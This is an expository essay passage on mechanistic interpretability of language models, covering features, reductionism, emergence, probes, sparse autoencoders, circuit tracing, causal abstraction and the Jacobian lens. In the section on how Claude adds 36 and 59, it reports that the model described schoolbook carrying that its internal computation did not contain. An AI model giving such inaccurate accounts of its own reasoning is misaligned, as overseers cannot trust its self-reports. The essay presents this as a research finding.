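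Many networks also apply an activation function, which may replace every negative number with 0. This leaves layout 1 unchanged, but in layout 2 it turns the −1 for "dog" into 0, so "dog" would reach the next layer as half plural and half animal. Olah thinks activation functions therefore make features more likely to line up with single neurons, much as processors that work on bytes encourage programmers to store one thing per byte. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so trying to understand a network one neuron at a time often fails.

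In practice, a feature is a pattern in activations that researchers take to represent one thing, such as a city or a grammatical role. Olah finds it surprisingly hard to say what counts as one thing. If a feature must be a property people can name, the definition excludes anything in the network that they don't yet understand. If any function of the input qualifies, "car and cat" is as good a feature as "car". He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations divide, though he admits this is fuzzier.

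### Checking a reading without a designer

If a reverse engineer labels a memory cell "hourly wage" and the programmer explains that it holds the overtime rate, the engineer was wrong. Naur would say that the programmer has the theory of the program. A trained network has no programmer with such a theory. Yudkowsky's chess programmer chose which voltages would represent a knight, but nobody makes that choice for a network trained on records of chess games, and the network may not represent knights as a separate kind of thing.

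Researchers therefore have to use evidence from the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property. Take the property of being a plural noun:

1. *Information*: someone can tell from the activations whether the noun is plural.
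2. *Use*: if researchers remove that information, the network gets worse at tasks that need it, such as choosing between "is" and "are".
3. *Misrepresentation*: if researchers insert the pattern for a plural noun where the noun is singular, the network becomes more likely to treat it as plural and continue "the dog" with "are".

The second and third criteria require interventions, so they would exclude the transistors that only happened to switch in step with the screen's brightness. These tests are a good substitute for a designer's explanation of what a pattern does. But researchers must already have the idea of a plural before they can test for it, and the tests can't separate two properties that coincide in every text the researchers try.

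### Five levels, and Marr's three

A language model has at least five levels:

| Level | Example of what it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| chip physics | electrons and transistors | engineers' designs |
| arithmetic | multiplication, addition and rounding | engineers' designs |
| architecture | the order of the calculations | developers' choices |
| learned features and algorithms | a pattern for plural nouns and the steps that use it | training |
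| behaviour | answers, refusals and mistakes | all of the above, and the input |

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the architecture of the transformer. A common tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Each layer then updates these vectors, partly with information from earlier tokens, and a last step gives a probability for every possible next token. These steps are part of the architecture, whereas a claim about learned features would be that the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier.

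The three levels at which He, Achterberg and colleagues recommend studying a network match those the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for any information-processing system. Marr called them the *computational* level (what problem the system solves, and why), the *algorithmic* level (its representations and procedure) and the *implementation* level (the physical parts). One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, so the total doesn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters them. Its algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left, carrying when needed, and either gears or transistors could implement that procedure.

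Authors who apply Marr's levels to language models disagree about where the algorithm is. Keller and Eisenmann say it is well defined, because the software specifies a series of matrix multiplications (operations that multiply and add tables of numbers). Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign the matrix multiplications to the implementation level and look for the algorithm in what training has produced. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also treats the algorithm as something training produces, but adds that networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Olah's comparison favours looking for the algorithm in what training produced, because someone who knows only the matrix multiplications is like someone who knows a processor's instruction set but not which program it is running.

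Ku and colleagues point out that people do specify one thing exactly, the training objective, which for most of a language model's training is to predict the next token. Some researchers inferred from this that models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where how common it is should make no difference. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely sequence of words.

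This is good evidence that people can predict some of a network's behaviour without looking at its parameters. But it only helps us predict the model's errors and doesn't explain how the model counts. Keller and Eisenmann stress that researchers have failed to predict many abilities from the objective, the data and the architecture. Developers also train current models further with other objectives, so these numbers are unlikely to hold for those models.

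### The two reductionisms restated

For a language model, weak reductionism is the claim that the parameters, the input and the sampling choices (the random picks of the next token) fix the output. This is true once we add the details of rounding, which made the Qwen model give 80 different answers to one prompt. The network's own arithmetic is a rule for working out the output, and anyone with a copy of the network can follow it. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that a network with fixed parameters is in theory deterministic, but writes that nobody can determine in advance whether it will recognise the next picture of a cat, because there is no rule to check.

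Strong reductionism for networks is the view that a model's parameters and activations alone are enough to deduce both how it will behave in general and what it represents.

A model's behaviour can be deduced in principle if "behaviour" means sequences of tokens. A real model has a maximum prompt length, so a computer with unlimited time and memory could calculate its output probabilities for every possible prompt. But people usually want to know things like whether the model ever gives dangerous medical advice. To answer that from token sequences, we need a bridge principle for identifying which sequences are dangerous medical advice, and that depends on facts about medicine as well as language.

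The part about representation is false if "alone" is meant strictly, because nothing in the parameters connects the number 359 with the letters "un". Developers could swap 359 and 71 throughout, along with the parameters attached to each, and the network would work as before. The connection is in the tokeniser's list, which is a separate file. A codebreaker might reconstruct that list by comparing the network's outputs with the statistics of English, but would then be using English text as well as the parameters.

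Even with the tokeniser's list, a network's parameters and training data don't determine what its features refer to, just as the payroll computer's voltages didn't determine whom a record was about. Two worlds could contain exactly the same texts about a small town, even though the town exists in one world and in the other a novelist invented it and everybody else copied the novelist. Training on these texts in the same order and from the same starting point would give the same parameters in both worlds, but the network's features would represent a real town only in the first.

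Some features can be interpreted with much less information from outside the network. For example, a feature might track whether the text contains an unclosed bracket. The bracket is in the input, so the parameters, the activations and the tokeniser's vocabulary may be enough to establish what the feature represents. These cases resemble Abbott's word processor, whose code defines what counts as a word. A researcher still needs the concept of a bracket to describe the feature, but could plausibly arrive at that concept by studying what the network does.

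Havlík's main claim is that nobody can deduce a model's capabilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons. This is correct, but it is consistent with strong reductionism. Nobody could deduce addition from the truth table of a single NAND gate either. The deduction also requires the wiring, and a network's parameters include the strength of every connection. Havlík also appeals to the philosopher Mark Bedau's version of weak emergence, in which one can derive a system's state only by simulating it. But a simulation is a derivation from the lower level, so this is no objection either.

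His argument is stronger as a claim about training. He thinks the only way to find out which abilities a network will acquire from a body of text is to train it. He cites experiments in which changing a single starting parameter by about one ten-billionth had as much effect as drawing all of them again at random. A prediction from the data alone would therefore have to cover many different possible networks. But researchers who study a finished network don't face this difficulty, because they already have its parameters.

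Havlík also argues that someone who sees only which input neurons are on and off cannot tell an instruction from an example or from the text of a task. Likewise, someone who sees only the bits in an ordinary computer cannot tell instructions from data. But an observer can also look at what the computer's decoder does with the bits, or at how a network's later layers respond to the input. So his argument doesn't show that the network's parameters and activations as a whole lack the distinction.

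### What would count as emergence in a network

Much of the debate about "emergent abilities" concerns something simpler, namely abilities that appear only in larger models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of adding three-digit numbers. They object to calling a jump in test scores emergence, partly because the jump can come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that each answer has three digits and that mistakes in different digits are independent. One can then calculate how often a model must get a single digit right in order to achieve its score for whole answers:

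| Parameters | Whole answers right | Single digits right, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

In the middle column, the ability seems to appear suddenly in the largest model, whereas the last column shows a much steadier improvement. The choice of measure doesn't explain every jump. Havlík cites a study in which some abilities stayed at the level of guessing until a model's errors in predicting text fell below a threshold, even with continuous measures.

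Krakauer and colleagues reserve "emergence" for cases where researchers can identify coarse-grained variables inside the network that predict its behaviour without the details of its weights and activations, whatever the shape of the curve. This is close to requiring closure. They note that engineered software always has such variables, but people rarely call it emergent because engineers put the variables there.

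They also distinguish *knowledge-out* from *knowledge-in* systems. In a gas, complex behaviour comes out of a vast number of nearly identical molecules following simple rules. In a brain, an economy or a language model, knowledge goes in because a complex environment shapes each part separately. A network might have acquired an ability by absorbing thousands of separate regularities from its training text, and it could then perform well without having a simpler level for researchers to find. Good performance is therefore not evidence of emergence, and researchers have to examine the network's internals to look for it.

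Other researchers trained a network only on legal moves in the board game Othello, and it seems to have formed an internal representation of the board. This network is the best candidate for Krakauer and colleagues, who consider the evidence provocative but incomplete, partly because another study described the network's internal model as a large collection of rules of thumb. Their standard is demanding, but it is the right one for strong reductionism, because a higher level can be derived from a lower one only if the higher level exists.

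### Explanations to extract

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more confident that such a level exists. They argue that a network can do well on new inputs only by exploiting regularities in its training data, and that these regularities make a shorter description possible. On their view, a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They allow that some networks have memorised answers or rely on sets of faulty rules of thumb.

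Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an extracted explanation to match the network step by step, not just in its outputs. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both give 5,050, but a description of how the first works would be false of the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this requirement explanatory faithfulness, and define it as a close match between the explanation's intermediate values and the network's activations at each layer.

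A complete copy of the network would pass this test without explaining anything, so people must also be able to understand the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They therefore need a further assumption, Explanatory Optimism. In its weaker version, this is the assumption that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. It would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it as a conjecture and don't argue for it.

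Even a successful explanation would depend on choices people made. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding features that is built on the assumptions that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. The precision an explanation needs also depends on its purpose, since guaranteeing that a model is safe takes more detail than roughly steering it. These choices don't make explanations arbitrary. An engineer who treats an adder's voltages as 0s and 1s has also chosen a level of precision, but can still be wrong about what the adder does.

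Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks an example of "the pitfalls of reductionism", because researchers know every part of a network and still don't understand the whole. This is a gap in explanation, and strong reductionism doesn't imply that such a gap can be closed.

### The case against starting at the bottom

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the whole programme of mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake. It was partly a response to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had called for more work on interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scan of AI models within five to ten years. The essay compares language models with the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing molecules. It also argues that no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph,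 could capture the behaviour of a model whose parameters fill terabytes. If one could, developers would not have needed such a large model. Any summary must also leave out unusual cases, where failures are often most dangerous.

Olah had already answered much of the argument from size in 2022. Nobody can summarise a compiled operating system in a paragraph either, yet people often understand one by working through it a part at a time. An explanation of how a system works also need not reproduce everything the system stores. Someone can explain how to look up a number in a telephone directory without reciting the directory. The worry about unusual cases is more serious, because an explanation that holds for typical prompts may not hold for others.

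The comparison with the weather supports a different conclusion from the essay's, because forecasters work at an intermediate level that suits the problem. They skip the molecules but use equations from physics to calculate how pressure, temperature and wind change from place to place. In *representation engineering*, which the essay recommends, researchers also look inside the network, at patterns of activity across many neurons, and change them to alter behaviour. Olah's features can be patterns across many neurons too, so the two sides are closer than the essay's contrast between "bottom-up" and "top-down" suggests. They differ mostly over whether researchers should also trace how one pattern produces the next.

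The essay's other argument is based on the field's record. It lists methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed, and notes that Google DeepMind had reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. This is fair evidence against particular methods. But the list also includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most for an output. Olah presents these as an alternative to reverse engineering, so their failure is only weak evidence against reverse engineering.

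### "Just" autocomplete

Public arguments about language models involve a different kind of reductionism. In *Against LLM Reductionism*, Grunewald (2023) grants that there is some truth in calling models "just" pattern matchers, look-up tables or autocomplete. He objects that people use these descriptions to suggest further conclusions that are false or at least unproven, such as that models only memorise and cannot handle anything unlike their training data. A reader of his post compared calling models "just token predictors" to saying that human decisions are just the result of physical law. *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026) makes a similar complaint about people who dismiss AI as "just next-token prediction".

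Saying that a system "just" does something adds the claim that nothing else of interest is true of it, which is not part of either weak or strong reductionism. For example, a chess program works entirely by switching transistors, but it also plays chess. "Predicts the next token" describes a model's output and most of its training objective, but not how it produces that output. The look-up table is the easiest of the three to rule out, at least in its literal form. A table covering every prompt of only ten tokens would need 10⁵⁰ rows, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so it must calculate its answer to most prompts instead of retrieving it. Researchers can find out whether that calculation is sophisticated or crude only by examining particular networks.

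### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

Other writers infer from the strength of language models that people can't explain them. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers this as a proof by contradiction. It uses the example of expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that applied if–then rules which developers had drawn from interviews with specialists:

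1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model does.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

The proof depends on using "expert system" in two senses. In step 3 it means any set of readable rules, but the evidence for step 4 covers only the rules that people managed to write down in a few decades of interviews. By the same reasoning, the weak chess programs of the 1960s would have proved that no program with hand-written rules could beat a world champion, but IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

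Step 4 also has a direct counterexample. The network's own arithmetic is a finite list of instructions, such as "multiply these two numbers and add the result to that one". Each instruction is readable, and together they do everything the model does. Cheng could reply that nobody would understand such a list. But then "human-readable" would have to mean short enough to understand, and the conclusion would be only that no short set of rules reproduces the whole model, which is plausible but much less surprising.

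Even this weaker conclusion doesn't show that the valuable capabilities are the unexplainable ones. A system can be too complicated to summarise as a whole even when many of its useful parts are simple. Adding numbers correctly, for example, is valuable, and a page of rules describes it completely.

Cheng's deeper reason is that human language and logic are discrete, while a network is a continuous system in which billions of parameters all influence one another at once. But a language model's parameters stay fixed in use, a digital chip stores them with a limited number of digits, and the calculation proceeds layer by layer. Cheng also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to rule out models explaining themselves. Under that theorem, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. The theorem doesn't imply that a system cannot describe itself,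 and Gödel's proof works by encoding statements about the system within the system.

Cheng cites a result from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how short a description can be, showing that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. This is a better basis for pessimism, and it supports the AI Frontiers essay's worry about unusual cases. How much it matters depends on which inputs the explanation gets wrong and by how much, and the theorem doesn't determine that for any particular model. Cheng accepts that local and approximate explanations still have scientific and safety value.

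## Recovering concepts and algorithms from activations and parameters

Researchers need an explanation before they can find out which inputs it gets wrong. They can look for one in a network's activations using probes, sparse dictionaries and circuit tracing, or in its parameters using parameter decomposition.

### What each method takes in and returns

A *probe* is a small model that predicts one property of the input from the network's activations. To build one for plural nouns, researchers label many nouns as singular or plural, record the activations that each noun produces at some layer, and fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations. For the two neurons that stored the sum and the difference of "plural" and "animal", the formula would be half the sum of their activations. Researchers then test the probe on new nouns and count how often it is right. High accuracy shows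 that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

A *sparse dictionary* doesn't require anyone to choose a property first. It takes in activations from a large body of text and finds a long list of directions, a few of which add up to each activation vector. In the usual version, the sparse autoencoder, training looks for directions *dᵢ* and strengths *fᵢ* (none of them negative) that keep

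*‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ*

as small as possible on average, where *x* is an activation vector. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *x*. The second penalises total strength, which in practice leaves most strengths at zero, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. Each direction is a candidate feature, and a person or another language model labels it after reading the texts in which it is most active.

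The penalty on total strength matters because a network can store more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three features with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The three directions add to zero, so the activations (1, 0) could come from the first feature alone at strength 1, or from all three at strengths 2, 1 and 1. The penalty favours the first description because its total strength is 1 instead of 4. If the network had activated all three features, the dictionary would be wrong.

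*Circuit tracing* is a method for finding how features affect one another on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, replaces a language model's blocks of neurons with a substitute that imitates them and is easier to interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, using a substitute with 30 million features. For each prompt, they calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the next token, deleted the weak links, and drew the rest as a graph. The graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for whatever the substitute gets wrong. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one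 word rather than another.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their conclusions on the original model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

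*Parameter decomposition* starts from the network's parameters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats them as one long list of numbers and splits it into several lists of the same length, called components, which add up to the original. Training favours simple components, and as few of them as possible for any one input. For a small example, take the layer that recovers "plural" and "animal" from the same two neurons. It has four parameters:

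| Output | Parameter for first neuron | Parameter for second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| plural | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| animal | 0.5 | −0.5 |

One component could contain the top row and another the bottom row, with zeros elsewhere. Then "spoons" uses only the first component, "dog" only the second, "dogs" both and "spoon" neither, which makes four uses. Splitting the table by columns would take five uses for the same words, so the method would split it by rows.

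*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives a reason for working with parameters. Activation-based methods show what was active on a given input and what it did, but they provide no standard way to divide the model itself into reusable parts. The paper also describes a later version of the method, which learns how important each component is for an input instead of keeping a preset number of the most important ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops the approach further and again looks for small sets of components that are necessary and sufficient for the network's output.

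People's concepts come into all four methods, but at different points:

| Method | Takes in | Returns | Where human concepts come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| probe | activations and labelled inputs | a prediction of one property | the choice of property, the labels |
| sparse dictionary | activations from many texts | a long list of directions | the labels for directions |
| circuit tracing | a prompt and a substitute model | a graph of features | the choice of prompt, the labels, the grouping of features |
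| parameter decomposition | parameters and many inputs | components that add up to the parameters | the labels for components |

A probe can find only what researchers thought of looking for. The other methods could find a pattern that nobody has a concept for, but someone would have to interpret it before it could be part of an explanation, as Jonas and Kording needed a list of known signals to interpret what they found in the microprocessor. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand and describe the resulting diagrams as subjective simplifications. They chose the labels and groups before they measured the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. They also report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are therefore good evidence that certain mechanisms exist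 in the model, but not of how common they are.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

One of these cases is the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each relevant feature was active, to find out what it responds to. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 produces a regular grid of points, and one that responds to sums near 92 produces a diagonal band.

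The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main parallel routes. On the rough route, a feature for adding a number near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact route, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. The rough route can be off by up to 4 without causing a mistake, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart.

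Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in a conversation, and asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before at the point where the model gave the sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

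The model's explanation is partly right. Like many people, it has memorised that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. But the graph contains no carried 1 and no separate sum for the tens. This is good but not conclusive evidence against the schoolbook account, because the graph leaves out part of what the model does.

The evidence for the exact route is stronger because Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in other texts. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. The researchers had used sums to label the feature "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". When they replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998, as the labels implied.

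Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account of how three other language models add. They find that these models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and propose that the models add two numbers by combining their rotations, like the hands of a clock. On a dial with ten marks 36 degrees apart, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The models are different, so both accounts may be right. But a dial and a memorised table would also give the same last digit for every sum, so the two accounts might describe the same process.

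### What a model can put into words

If a model's account of its own arithmetic can be wrong, it would be useful to know which of its internal states it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) study this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that mostly work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. The researchers looked for something in Claude models that does the same job as this workspace, and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

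Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works out which words an activation vector disposes the model to produce. A small change to the activations *h* at layer *ℓ* alters the activations in the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

*J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ*

Multiplying *h* by *J_ℓ* and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens show what the model is ready to write about. The calculation also gives each token a direction at each layer, so researchers can replace one word's direction in the activations with another's.

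In one example, the researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens's list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, with randomly chosen swaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new word 54% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each did so 70% of the time.

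Other parts of the activations might represent the spider just as effectively, so these swaps do not show that the lens directions have a special role. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found the representation of each unspoken concept differently, by averaging the activations from many prompts that imply it. They split this representation into a sum of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

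The lens directions matter more for some tasks than for others. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also have represented the language in another form. The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed.

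The tool has several limits. It has a direction only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads) shows up as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, including nearly all of those from the first third of the layers. Swaps often fail. One test put the same concept into several questions, such as ones about a country's capital, language and continent. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps, and number words did particularly badly.

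The lens did work for one calculation. While Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers. This suggests how a model could have access to the intermediate results of a calculation without having access to its own method. The lens shows 21, but not whether the model got it by carrying digits or by combining a rough estimate with a last digit. The same may have been true of 36 + 59, though an older and smaller model did that sum.

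### Whether networks share human concepts

The interventions are good evidence that some patterns in these models work much as the corresponding human concepts do. Lindsey and colleagues described to a model a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt did not contain the word, and the model suggested asking about the patient's vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about her appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. Some concepts are also shared between languages. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and found the English word "big" in the lens's list. After they swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

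However, a pattern can pass such tests without having the same boundaries as the human concept. In the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues sometimes needed a stronger intervention to replace Texas with a place that was not an American state. They suggest that such places fit the model's procedure less naturally. If so, the features that people label "Texas" may be tied to a category such as "American state", even though countries also have capitals.

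The methods are also better at finding familiar concepts than unfamiliar ones. The Jacobian lens returns only tokens from the vocabulary, so it cannot find a concept that people have no word for. Its directions account for no more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues compared these directions with the features of a sparse dictionary and found that the features outside them were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. This makes it less likely that the remaining variance consists of the "alien concepts" Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about, but the comparison covers only features that the dictionary found and someone could label.

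Addition is an intermediate case. Anyone can understand the step "the sum is near 92", although it is not part of the method children learn at school. A network can therefore use concepts people understand in a procedure they would not have expected.

### Transplanting a value from one run to another

An algorithm specifies which values depend on which others, so a list of labelled features does not fully describe one. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. They change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether both give the same output.

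Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and researchers want to know which two it adds first. They run it on the base input (1, 2, 3) and on the source input (4, 5, 7). They then rerun the base input, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate sum with those from the source run. If the network adds *a* and *b* first, the transplanted value is 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it adds *b* and *c* first, the transplanted value is 12 and the output should be 1 + 12 = 13.

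An output of 12 would rule out *b* + *c*, but an output of 13 would not prove it. A network that adds *a* and *c* first would also give 13, because 11 + 2 = 13. Changing the source input to (4, 9, 7) separates all three:

| Numbers added first | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 9, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 9 + 3 = 12 | 13 + 3 = 16 |
| *b* and *c* | 12 + 1 = 13 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
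| *a* and *c* | 11 + 2 = 13 | 11 + 2 = 13 |

Without a transplant, all three give 6 for the base input, so ordinary input-output tests could not tell them apart. Researchers repeat the transplant with many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of transplants after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Researchers must also decide where in the network to look, because the intermediate sum may be spread across several neurons. For example, one neuron might hold *a* + *b* − *c* and another *c*, and a later layer might add the first to twice the second to output *a* + *b* + *c*. On the base input the two neurons hold 0 and 3, and on the source input (4, 5, 7) they hold 2 and 7. Transplanting either neuron's value by itself does not give 12. But the two values always add up to *a* + *b*, so researchers can set their sum to 9 while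 leaving *c* at 3. The neurons then hold 6 and 3, and the later layer outputs 12.

An alignment map is a rule that translates a network's activations into separate variables and back. This one is linear, meaning that it only multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds the results. Researchers usually train the map until the transplants have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

### Many explanations of one small network

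Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such methods lead to only one explanation. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", and gave it only two hidden layers of three neurons each so that they could check every possible explanation. One algorithm for this task is "*a* or *b*, but not both", and another is "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". They counted 56 formulas of limited depth that compute "exclusive or" using only "and", "or" and "not".

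They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that agreed with the activations at every step. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or about 45,500 in all. They did not count readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, a swap that lets the same physical gate be called either "and" or "or".

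They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and using transplants to look for neurons that carry out its steps. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm's steps and groups of neurons. Both algorithms had perfect matches in the same network.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading.

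A circuit can give the right answers by itself without being what the whole network relies on, so the search for circuits sets a low standard. The total also combines two kinds of disagreement. If two neurons hold the same value, the same algorithm has two possible locations, which is much less troubling than two different algorithms with perfect scores. Most importantly, "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from small random variations the researchers added, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation.

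Méloux and colleagues' own results support this last point. When they trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. The extra tasks ruled out some explanations, as multiplication ruled out one reading of the adder's voltages. Beyond four gates, the number fell little further, and it generally stayed above one. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. Those layers had only three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about large networks.

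### When researchers allow any alignment map

The search for matches in the small network assigned each step of the algorithm to particular neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when the alignment map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, if the following conditions hold:

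1. It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The network that adds three numbers shows roughly why. Suppose it adds *a* and *b* first, but someone claims that it adds *b* and *c* first. Every input has its own activations, so a complicated enough alignment map can identify the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7) from their activations and compute that *b* + *c* is 5 for the first and 12 for the second. After the transplant, the map has to turn the values *a* = 1 and *b* + *c* = 12 back into activations. Any activations that make the network output 13 will do, and the third condition guarantees that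 some exist. The test then confirms the false claim, because the alignment map has done the calculation that the network was supposed to do. The mapping that made a rock run a program had a similar flaw.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train one for a language task. A typical prompt mentions Juana and Kristi, then stops just after the "to" in a clause about Kristi giving something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names, then selects the right one. The researchers used models from Pythia, an openly available family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

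With a complicated map, the algorithm matched models with 100% accuracy even when their parameters were still random. It could also be aligned with the two smallest trained models, which had not learned the task, so the problem extends beyond the theorem's conditions. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map gave nearly perfect results from the start of training. A linear map approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

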